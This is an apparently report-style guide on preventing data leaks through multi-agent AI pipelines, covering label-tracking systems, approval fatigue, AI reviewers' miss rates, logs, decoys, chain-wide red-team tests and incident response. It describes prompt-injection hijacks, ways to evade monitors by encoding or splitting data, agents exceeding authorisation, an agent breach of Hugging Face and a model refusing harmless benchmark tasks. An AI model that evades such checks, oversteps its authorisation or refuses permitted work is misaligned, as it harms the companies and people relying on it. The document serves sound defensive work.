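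For free text, the company might use a model to decide. Shim and colleagues built FLOWSEAL, in which ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When a release needs judgment, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text. That model doesn't see the agent's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check. In one attack, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. FLOWSEAL cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2 percent to 0.5 percent. Agents with FLOWSEAL completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defences.

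Shim and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, so their result shows only that the check works against misleading requests. A hijacked agent could encode the details in a way the checking model doesn't recognise, so the fixed query is safer for the totals.

An untrusted label can also be too strict. A person can fix this by *endorsement*, which means marking the data as trusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email with ten things to do. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without separate approval for each. They chose not to offer declassification in the same way, because whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation. Approving one release is safer than making a file public for every later use.

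Endorsing a report should never cause the publishing agent to release it. But if the company accepts either rule, an employee who endorses a report may also remove the only reason to refuse to post it. This is another argument for always applying the reader rule to customer data.

### Copies that lose their labels

FLOWSH labels only data that passes through its own shell or through tools connected to it. Copying a file in any other way, even between two folders on the same computer, may remove the label.

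On Linux, GNU `cp`, GNU `tar` and `rsync` don't copy extended attributes unless the user asks them to. Git doesn't record these attributes, so a file that passes through a repository arrives without its label. Web uploads normally send only a file's name and contents, and cloud syncing services vary in whether they keep extended attributes. Moving a file within one disk keeps the label, but a text editor may save a document by replacing the old file with a new one, which might have no label.

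Windows has a simple integrity label, the *Mark of the Web*, which browsers attach to downloaded files. On NTFS disks, Windows stores the mark in a separate stream from the file's contents. A memory stick in the common exFAT format can't hold that stream, so a file copied to the stick and back loses the mark.

How the receiving system treats a file with no label matters most. Windows treats a file without the mark more or less like one created on that computer, so losing the mark makes the file more trusted. FLOWSH can instead treat an unlabeled file as untrusted and readable only by the user, as its example configuration does. With that configuration, the publishing agent couldn't post the report even if the hourly job ran outside FLOWSH and dropped the report's label.

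This default is safe but inconvenient, because it also blocks every harmless file that arrives without a label. An administrator who gets tired of the refusals might change the default to trusted and public. Any program that drops a label would then silently declassify the file, and a cloud drive or backup program could do this without anyone intending it.

The company should therefore send a harmless labelled file along each copying route on its map and check whether the label arrives with it. If a route drops labels, the signed job request described earlier could carry the label, since it already identifies the file by its fingerprint. The monitor has to supply the label, because a hijacked records agent would label the report as readable by anyone. A program on the receiving side would check the fingerprint and restore the label before the agent opens the file.

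Keeping labels from outside the system can be dangerous. If an archive from a stranger includes extended attributes, a program outside the monitor could restore a label the stranger chose. The receiving side should accept labels only from senders it recognises and give everything else the default label.

### Tests with an attacker in control of the model

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office tasks, such as answering questions from email, planning a week and fixing reported software problems. They also built 19 attacks by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and other material that the agent had to read. Eight were designed to send private data to the attacker's server, and the other 11 were designed to overwrite files that programs would later run.

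The researchers tested the defence as if every injection worked. Once the planted text reached GPT-6.2 Sol, the model they used, the attacker took full control of its output. The results should therefore also hold for a model that is weaker or easier to manipulate.

They compared FLOWSH with four alternatives. The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard sandbox was based on Claude Code's settings, with an allowlist of common sites and a block on writing to important configuration files. The strict sandbox blocked all file changes and allowed connections only to software package libraries. The simple label system treated the output of every command as untrusted and private. Each task and attack ran three times:

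| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

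The attack totals differ because the researchers counted only runs in which the planted text reached a model. All three successes against the standard sandbox were runs of the same attack, which wrote an editor's task file.

Zero successes in 40 independent runs would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent. These runs weren't fully independent, because each attack ran up to three times. The design is stronger evidence than the count, because the checks don't depend on the model's decisions.

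The tests also didn't cover attacks that send data out through a service the company already uses, because every attack that tried to send data out used the attacker's own server. FLOWSH gives each server one label, so if a company lists GitHub as a permitted reader of its code, the agent may send that code to any GitHub account, including an attacker's. The same weakness let files out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own address. Kim and colleagues suggest that FLOWSH could tell accounts apart by checking the credentials on each request, but it doesn't yet.

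The researchers also let either the reader rule or the trust rule suffice, and they did not test leaks that the agent started by itself. They note that removing the trust rule would catch private data leaked through the model's own mistakes, but would also lead to more approval requests and fewer completed tasks.

### What the labels cost

FLOWSH completed 88.2 percent of the office tasks with an ideal approver, who rejected everything the attacker had influenced and approved everything else. With nobody to ask, it completed 58.8 percent. The drop came entirely from one kind of task:

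| What the task needs to read | Completed with an ideal approver | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public data only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted data, some of it private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Public data, some of it untrusted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Both untrusted and private data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The records agent does this last kind of work, since it reads both customer records and notes from the web. An agent doing this work unattended would fail most of its tasks, at least if they involve sending something out. The company could avoid the problem by having one session read only the customer records and another read only the notes, though any report that needs both would have to wait for a person.

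The 15 runs with trusted private data went smoothly, with no approval requests, perhaps partly because the trust rule lets an agent that has read nothing untrusted send private data anywhere. If a company drops the rule, some of those tasks will probably need approval.

The six failures with an ideal approver instead happened because the agent had seen the untrusted labels and became too cautious, for example by not opening a link it needed.

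Kim and colleagues also tested FLOWSH on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. FLOWSH completed 67.8 percent of runs with an ideal approver and 61.8 percent with none. The lax sandbox completed about 78 percent in both cases. Of FLOWSH's 86 failed runs with an approver, 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, which FLOWSH doesn't allow. FLOWSH requested approval 0.4 times per completed task, compared with 9.7 times for the lax sandbox with a request before every command. These figures don't measure how carefully real people answer such requests, and the researchers did not test whether the information FLOWSH provides helps people decide.

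A single command took between 0.4 and 1 second with FLOWSH and less than 0.1 second with the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens. That overhead is probably acceptable for a job that runs once an hour.

Other systems that keep labels with saved data also complete far fewer tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that receives an invoice on Monday, saves it, and gets a request to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker planted a bank account in the invoice, the agent could still send money to that account on Tuesday. SPA stores each saved result with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the result. In tests with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. Genuine invoices also come from outside,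 so a strict rule against paying on the basis of untrusted data can block their payment too.

### Labels that spread too far

Some of this lost work is unavoidable, because the agent was about to send private data somewhere it shouldn't. Some comes from *over-labelling*, when data gets a more restrictive label than it needs.

FLOWSH over-labels in several ways. It counts a file as read if a command merely opens it. It also gives every output of a command the labels of all the command's inputs, even inputs opened after the output was written. For example, if a command writes a public summary and then opens a customer record, the summary is labeled private.

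The hourly job copies the whole output folder with one command, so a single private report would cause every copy to be labeled private, including a harmless notice about opening hours. The company could fix this by running a separate command for each file. The publishing agent should likewise start a new session for each report, because one private report in its context would restrict everything it wrote afterwards.

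More precise tracking inside each program could reduce over-labelling, but Kim and colleagues explain that it would need separate work for every programming language and could slow programs down. Another approach, used by Kolluri and colleagues in Prudentia, which builds on FIDES, is to tell the agent about the labels so that it can plan around them. Before the agent reads hidden untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list its next steps. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES with no human help, and reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

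Over-labelling also weakens security over time. Staff who see harmless files blocked every day will look for a way around the labels, and the easiest is to copy the files with a tool that drops the labels.

### Labels on messages between agents

FLOWSH tracks files and commands, but agents also send each other messages and divide up work. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling harmful requests that look innocent when split among several agents. For example, one agent might read a password file, another might rewrite its contents, and a third might send an email, though none of them would have the whole plan.

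SafeFlow uses seven labels, such as "sensitive read" and "external send". It attaches them to the original request and copies them whenever one agent passes work to another. It delays irreversible actions until it has checked the whole chain. If a path leads from a protected source to an outside recipient, SafeFlow blocks the final step.

SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate across four sets of tests from 69.3 percent with no defence to 12.7 percent. Agents still completed 90.6 percent of harmless tasks, compared with about 95 percent without SafeFlow. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, attack success rose to 22.8 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that losing labels at a handoff helps attacks succeed, even when each agent still checks its own actions.

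SafeFlow stops fewer attacks than FLOWSH did in its own tests because a model assigns some of SafeFlow's labels by judging what a request means. If the model misses a sensitive request, there may be no label to pass on. Attackers who hid the signs of danger succeeded 22.7 percent of the time on average. The two systems are also designed for different threats, so their rates aren't directly comparable. SafeFlow can catch a harmful request from the user, whom FLOWSH trusts.

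FLOWSH's approach suits the three-agent company's file handoffs better than SafeFlow's, because a file's label can be based on its source folder or server. SafeFlow would be more useful if the agents started sending each other free-text requests. It adds about 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

### Estimating influence afterwards

A strict label shows only that untrusted data could have influenced an action, but after an incident, an investigator wants to know whether it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which estimates this from an agent's logs.

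NeuroTaint first checks what the agent sent out for traces of a source. It can add a unique marker to incoming text and check whether it reappears, much as Anthropic marked its Slack thread. It also compares wording and meaning, so it can detect paraphrases. If it finds no trace, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained nothing of interest. For example, a poisoned search result might make an agent send its work to a different address without any of the result's text appearing in what it sends. NeuroTaint saves its records between sessions, so it can connect a report to a document the agent stored days earlier.

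The researchers built a test of 400 cases, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the real flows, and 92.1 percent of its alarms were correct. It missed about 13 flows and raised about 16 false alarms. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, which combines both kinds of error, while FIDES scored 0.522.

The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed to prevent leaks, not to explain them. FIDES treats every possible influence as real, which is sensible for preventing leaks but counts as a false alarm in this test. Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES misses the redirected search result. As Costa and colleagues describe it, FIDES should refuse that action under its trust rule, because the poisoned result would already have made the agent's context untrusted.

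NeuroTaint detects flows after they have happened, and it misses 13 in 200, which would be too many for a barrier. It could still help the company find over-labelling. If FLOWSH keeps refusing a certain kind of report and NeuroTaint finds no sign of private data in it, someone should check whether the work can be divided differently.

### Programs that can change a label

Labels on an agent's files, like the military classifications in the cascade problem, protect data only from programs that can't change them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the software that passes them on and enforces them among the parts of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure.

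FLOWSH prevents agents' commands from changing the labels, but it trusts everything else on the user's computer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that programs outside the sandbox can change labels. For example, if someone later installs a coding agent and runs it without FLOWSH under the same user account as the other agents, it might relabel a customer file as public or copy the contents into a new file.

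FLOWSH closes two of the gaps described earlier, because its sandbox hides the connection to Docker and doesn't support direct DNS lookups. But an agent's built-in tools for editing files or fetching web pages run outside the monitored shell, so the developer has to connect each one to FLOWSH's labels separately. An unconnected tool can write private data to a file without labelling it.

The first labels assigned to files need checking as well. In the office tests, the researchers labelled the task files by hand according to what each task involved. A company with years of shared folders would have to do the same for its own files or rely on the default. If someone labels a folder as public because it contained only press releases last year, FLOWSH could allow any customer list saved there without its own label to leave the company.

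## Approving, monitoring and testing transfers

FLOWSH and several other controls hold doubtful transfers until someone approves them. This protects the company only if the approver notices the bad ones.

### How often approvers notice

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests accumulated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97 percent by August 2026. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

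Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than usual.

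Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily approve actions carefully either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, so the exact percentage matters less than the gap between how carefully developers reviewed code and how carefully they approved actions.

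Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a second model that reviews each action. That model blocked 89 percent of the commands in the experiment. It does less well with *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model missed about 17 percent of these and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also blocked about 0.4 percent of benign commands.

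The 0.4 percent figure is based on 10,000 real commands, but the 17 percent miss rate reflects nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

### Why one step is not enough to judge

Suppose a person has to approve every action in the three-agent company. The first request is for the records agent to save a report in its output folder, which is its normal work. The hourly job makes no request because it is a script. The last request is for the publishing agent to post a report from its inbox, which is also its normal work. A careful approver might stop the post after noticing a customer's name in the report, but wouldn't know whether the customer had agreed to appear.

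An automatic reviewer has the same problem. In auto mode, Claude Code can write files inside its project without review, so the reviewer would never check a report saved there. The reviewer does check actions such as web requests, but it reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages from the reviewer's input so that text planted in them can't influence it. The publishing agent's reviewer would therefore see the post but not the report that led to it.

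Auto mode reviews a task before a subagent receives it, because afterwards the task looks like a request from the user. When the subagent finishes, auto mode reviews everything the subagent did and adds a warning to its results if something looks wrong. A file that reaches another agent through a scheduled copy would get neither review.

### What an approval request should contain

More information about an action doesn't help much if the approver doesn't know the rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked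 an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't tell it to leave other people's files alone.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates fell from between 67 and 92 percent to between 8 and 26 percent. They also tried nine models with one common checking procedure:

| What the reviewing model received | Bad actions missed, rule not stated | Bad actions missed, rule stated |
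|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus what the tools returned | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus facts such as each file's owner | 59% | 1% |

Facts about the target helped only when the rule was also available. Yang and colleagues took their rules from the same answers they used to define a bad action, so rules that a busy manager writes will probably work less well.

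For the publishing agent, a useful request might look like this:

```
action:      publish a post
recipient:   anyone on the internet
contents:    (the full text of the post)
data from:   customer records, readable by support and billing
             research notes, untrusted
path:        records agent → hourly job → publishing agent
asked by:    records agent, in a scheduled job for the sales manager
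rule:        this job may publish totals only
```

An approver who sees a customer's name under "contents" can refuse the request without understanding how any of the agents work. The "asked by" line shows which agent requested the post and on whose behalf, so the approver can also check with the sales manager.

The software that tracks labels and transfers should fill in the approval request, because a hijacked agent could make its own action sound safe. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer for the same reason. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, so the company may have to build such a request itself.

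Each approval should cover only one transfer. According to Kim and colleagues, a network approval in FLOWSH lets data with a particular label go to a particular destination during a single command. If nobody answers an approval request, the system should refuse the transfer. Similarly, when auto mode runs unattended, it ends the session after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

The company should also ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read it. They are therefore likely to give more attention to one request for each finished post than to a request for every step that led to it.

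### A log that connects the steps

If customer details do appear on the site, the company has to find out how they got there. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that fragmented logs hide the path through a group of agents, and recommends one unified log of all exchanges between them. When agents exchange files, the log needs to record:

- which agent or program wrote the file, and in which session
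- the file's fingerprint
- every copy, and the program that made it
- every agent or program that read the file
- what each reader did next

For the leak in the example, the log might contain these entries:

| Time | Program and session | Action | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:12 | Research agent, R81 | Fetched a web page | 5c1e |
| 13:13 | Research agent, R81 | Wrote a file in the notes folder | 90ab |
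| 13:40 | Records agent, C17 | Read the notes | 90ab |
| 13:41 | Records agent, C17 | Read a customer record | 3f72 |
| 13:42 | Records agent, C17 | Wrote a report in the output folder | d418 |
| 14:00 | Hourly job, J14 | Copied the report to the inbox | d418 |
| 14:03 | Publishing agent, P09 | Read the copy | d418 |
| 14:04 | Publishing agent, P09 | Published a post | e6b0 |

An investigator starts with the post and works backwards. Session P09 published it a minute after reading file d418. That file's fingerprint also appears in the hourly job's entry and in session C17, so the records agent wrote the report. Session C17 had read a customer record and the notes from session R81, which had just fetched a web page.

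The fingerprint connects copies of the same file, even if the job renames them. It can't connect the notes to the report, because the records agent wrote new text, which has a different fingerprint. The session number connects them by showing that one session read the first file and wrote the second.

This log shows that the web page could have influenced the post but doesn't prove that it did. If session C17 had read fifty files, all fifty would be possible causes. The log should therefore also record who or what started each session and what task the session received. If the task was to count customers by region, the investigator can see that opening one customer's record and writing about it was not part of the task.

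Once the investigator suspects the web page, they can also use the log to trace forward to every other session that read the notes and every file those sessions wrote.

Agents shouldn't write these entries themselves. The operating system can record reads and writes, the hourly job can record copies, and the proxy can record posts. Entries are hardest to get when an ordinary program picks up an agent's file. Cohen and colleagues advise buyers of coding agents to ask what record the product creates when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote, and whether it can distinguish files the user created from files the agent created. Their company sells a monitor that records this, but buyers can ask these questions without it.

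A log of transfers is fairly small because it leaves out the agents' reasoning and the contents of files. Leaving out the contents also avoids creating another copy of the customer data. But an ordinary fingerprint of something very short, such as a file containing only a phone number, can reveal the contents to anyone who computes the fingerprint of every possible number and looks for a match. Computing the fingerprints with a secret key prevents this.

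### Decoys and canary strings

A log helps after somebody notices a leak. To detect leaks sooner, the company can plant data that should never move. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a *honeytoken* as a piece of data whose only purpose is to raise an alert when someone accesses it. A common kind is a fake password or key that gives no access but triggers an alert when anyone tries to use it.

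The company could also add invented customers to its records, each with a unique name and an email address that the company controls. Software would search the publishing agent's inbox, outgoing requests and public posts for those names and addresses. If a message arrived at one of the addresses, somebody outside the company would almost certainly have the data. Using different invented customers in each database would show which database the data came from.

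The records agent reads customer records as part of its job, so an alert every time it read a decoy customer record would be useless. An alert should occur only when a decoy leaves the places where it belongs. A backup program might set off a few alerts at first, and these are worth checking because each may reveal a transfer missing from the company's map. The query that produces the public totals should exclude the decoys.

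A *canary string* is a unique, meaningless piece of text that somebody adds to a document to detect where it goes. Anthropic used one to mark the Slack thread where staff shared the working prompt from the February exercise. The string could show that an agent had picked up the prompt but couldn't stop the agent from following the prompt. Such prompts, and files that investigators save after an attack, are safer stored where no agent can read them.

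Alerts from decoys are useful partly because they are rare. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to connect thousands of minor events across several systems, because the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Hugging Face's monitoring rated the alert too low to contact the staff on call, which delayed the response.

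Cox argues that an alert from a decoy credential is clear enough to justify waking someone up, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Cox's company sells decoys, but OpenAI has also recommended them, reasoning that an attacking agent slows down if it can't tell whether a credential is real.

### What monitoring can miss

Most of these checks look for exact matches, so an attacker can evade them by rewriting, encoding or splitting up the data. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies two possible defenses. One keeps a running estimate of how much an agent has leaked during a conversation. The other checks a model's internal activity, before it writes anything, for signs that it is using a credential.

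Isolation also hides an agent's activity from security software. Many companies run this software on every computer to detect suspicious programs. When Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine, the software could detect that the machine was running but couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The records agent would have the same problem in a sealed container. The company can still log every file that enters or leaves the container through its shared folders and every request at its proxy. Because software outside the container makes these logs, an agent inside can't tamper with them.

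Monitoring also has to cover the systems where the agents run. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were running in internal research systems. OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used in production would have flagged their activity as unsafe.

Finally, an alert may come too late to prevent a leak. A monitor that finds a decoy in the publishing agent's inbox can stop the post, but one that finds it on the public site can only limit how many people see it. The company should put its first check at the inbox and automatically suspend the publishing agent if that check raises an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

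### Testing the whole chain

The company can look for leaks itself before an attacker does. Testing each agent separately would miss the route in the example, so the test has to follow data from the customer records to the outside:

1. Build a copy of the system with the same agents, permissions, settings and scheduled jobs. Fill it with invented customers, and replace the public site with a private test site.
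2. Give each invented customer a unique marker. Set up a receiving address that the tester owns, and use only web pages and accounts that the tester controls.
3. Switch off one important control, such as the check on the report's format, and confirm that a marker can get out. Otherwise a later failure might only mean that the test was broken.
4. Switch the control back on. Place a file containing a marker wherever the first agent could have written one.
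5. Let the jobs and triggers run as usual, including overnight jobs and later sessions.
6. Look for the marker at the receiving address, on the test site, in the inbox, in logs and in the agents' memory. Check for altered versions as well.
7. Note which control stopped each attempt and how far the data got, then restore the copy to its original state.

Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* recommends using harmless markers of this kind and scoring a test by its effect. An agent's reply is poor evidence because the agent may refuse after it has already sent the data, or report sending something that a proxy blocked.

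In step 4, the tester writes the file directly instead of trying to trick the records agent into writing it. This treats the records agent as fully compromised, much as Kim and colleagues did when they tested FLOWSH. The result stays valid even if the company changes the model or an attacker finds better wording. The tester should repeat the exercise for each of the other agents, treating that agent as compromised.

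It also avoids a problem with testing models. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect this was because it associated the benchmark with attacks. If an agent refuses a task because it looks like a test, the company learns little about how the agent would behave in ordinary work.

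One successful defence on one route isn't enough, so the tester should vary the conditions:

| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Entry point | A web page, a customer's comment field, a file from an employee, the records agent itself |
| Trigger | A new file, a schedule, a signed request, an agent's next start |
| Copy method | The hourly job, a cloud drive, an archive, copying by hand |
| Form of the data | Plain text, a translation, several small pieces |

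These examples give 192 combinations, though some won't exist in a particular company. Ordinary software can run most of them overnight. The tester should also make parts of the system fail on purpose. For example, if the program that restores labels crashes, the transfer should stop rather than continue without a label.

The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes an agent, model, tool, folder or permission, and after any update, such as the one that made Claude Code read AGENTS.md files.

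### Reading a result of zero

Suppose no attack gets through. If attacks really succeed at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large
```

| Successful attacks | 95% upper bound, if the attempts are independent |
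|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% |
| 0 of 40 | 7% |
| 0 of 720 | 0.4% |
| 0 of 949 | 0.3% |

The 40 attempts come from FLOWSH, and the 949 were made against each model with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a slightly higher bound of 0.4 percent because they use a different method.

Repeating an attack adds less evidence than trying a new one. The 720 attempts, from a test that Anthropic commissioned, were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If a scenario always gives the same result, the test counts as only 72 attempts, and the bound rises to about 4 percent. The 949 runs in MultiAgentDojo combine 97 tasks with only 35 attackers' goals. If the goal alone decided the outcome, the bound would be about 8 percent. For each test, the right bound is somewhere between this higher figure and the one that treats every run as independent,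 depending on how much the results vary from run to run.

Repeating a test adds almost nothing when the control contains no model. A script that rejects a file with an extra field will reject it every time, so the company should instead look for other kinds of file that the script might accept.

These bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can adjust an attack after each failure. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. Repeated attempts alone could explain that increase, but a test that tries each attack only once would miss it. In the 72-scenario test, the attackers tuned their attacks on Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models tested. Attacks tuned on the tested models might have succeeded more often.

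The company should therefore let its testers see why an attempt failed and try again. After fixing what they find, it should test with attacks that the people making the fixes haven't seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. Apollo shared some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

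### An acceptance checklist

Before the company lets the chain handle real customer records, it should be able to answer yes to each of these:

- Does every route from private data to an exit have at least one control that works whatever the models do?
- Did those controls hold when the tester treated each agent in turn as fully compromised?
- Did a marker get out when the tester switched the relevant control off?
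- Could someone who didn't run the test trace a marker back to its source using only the log?
- Did a test alert reach a person, and did it arrive before the data left?
- Did the testers have a chance to adapt their attacks?
- Has the company tested the system since its last change?
- Does a named person have the authority and the means to stop every exit and copying job at any hour?

### When someone finds a hop

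The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to write and test procedures for a compromised agent in advance. For a leak through copied files, the company should act in this order:

1. **Close the exits.** Block the publishing agent's posts and the research agent's web requests at their proxies, and take down anything already published. Nobody can recall data that an outsider has received, so this comes first.
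2. **Stop the copying jobs.** Suspend the hourly job, cloud syncing and any schedule or watched folder that could start an agent. Otherwise the next run may deliver the same file again.
3. **Revoke the tokens.** Cancel every token and key that the affected agents could use, then try each one to confirm that it no longer works, because it is easy to cancel the wrong one, as Cline did.
4. **Clear the planted files and memory.** Save copies for the investigation where no agent can read them. Then remove the files, changed settings, scheduled tasks and memory entries that the log connects to the hop.

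If the log shows that a working credential has already left the company, someone should revoke it immediately while others block the routes data can leave by. An outsider can use a stolen credential from anywhere, so blocking the company's own agents won't stop its use.

The company clears planted files last because they can do little while the agents are stopped, and deleting them early would destroy evidence. But it has to finish clearing them before it restarts anything, because agents reload their memory when they start. Copies may survive in backups, so the company should check any folder it restores. It can then rerun the test for the route that failed and restart the agents one at a time, keeping the exits closed until the test passes.
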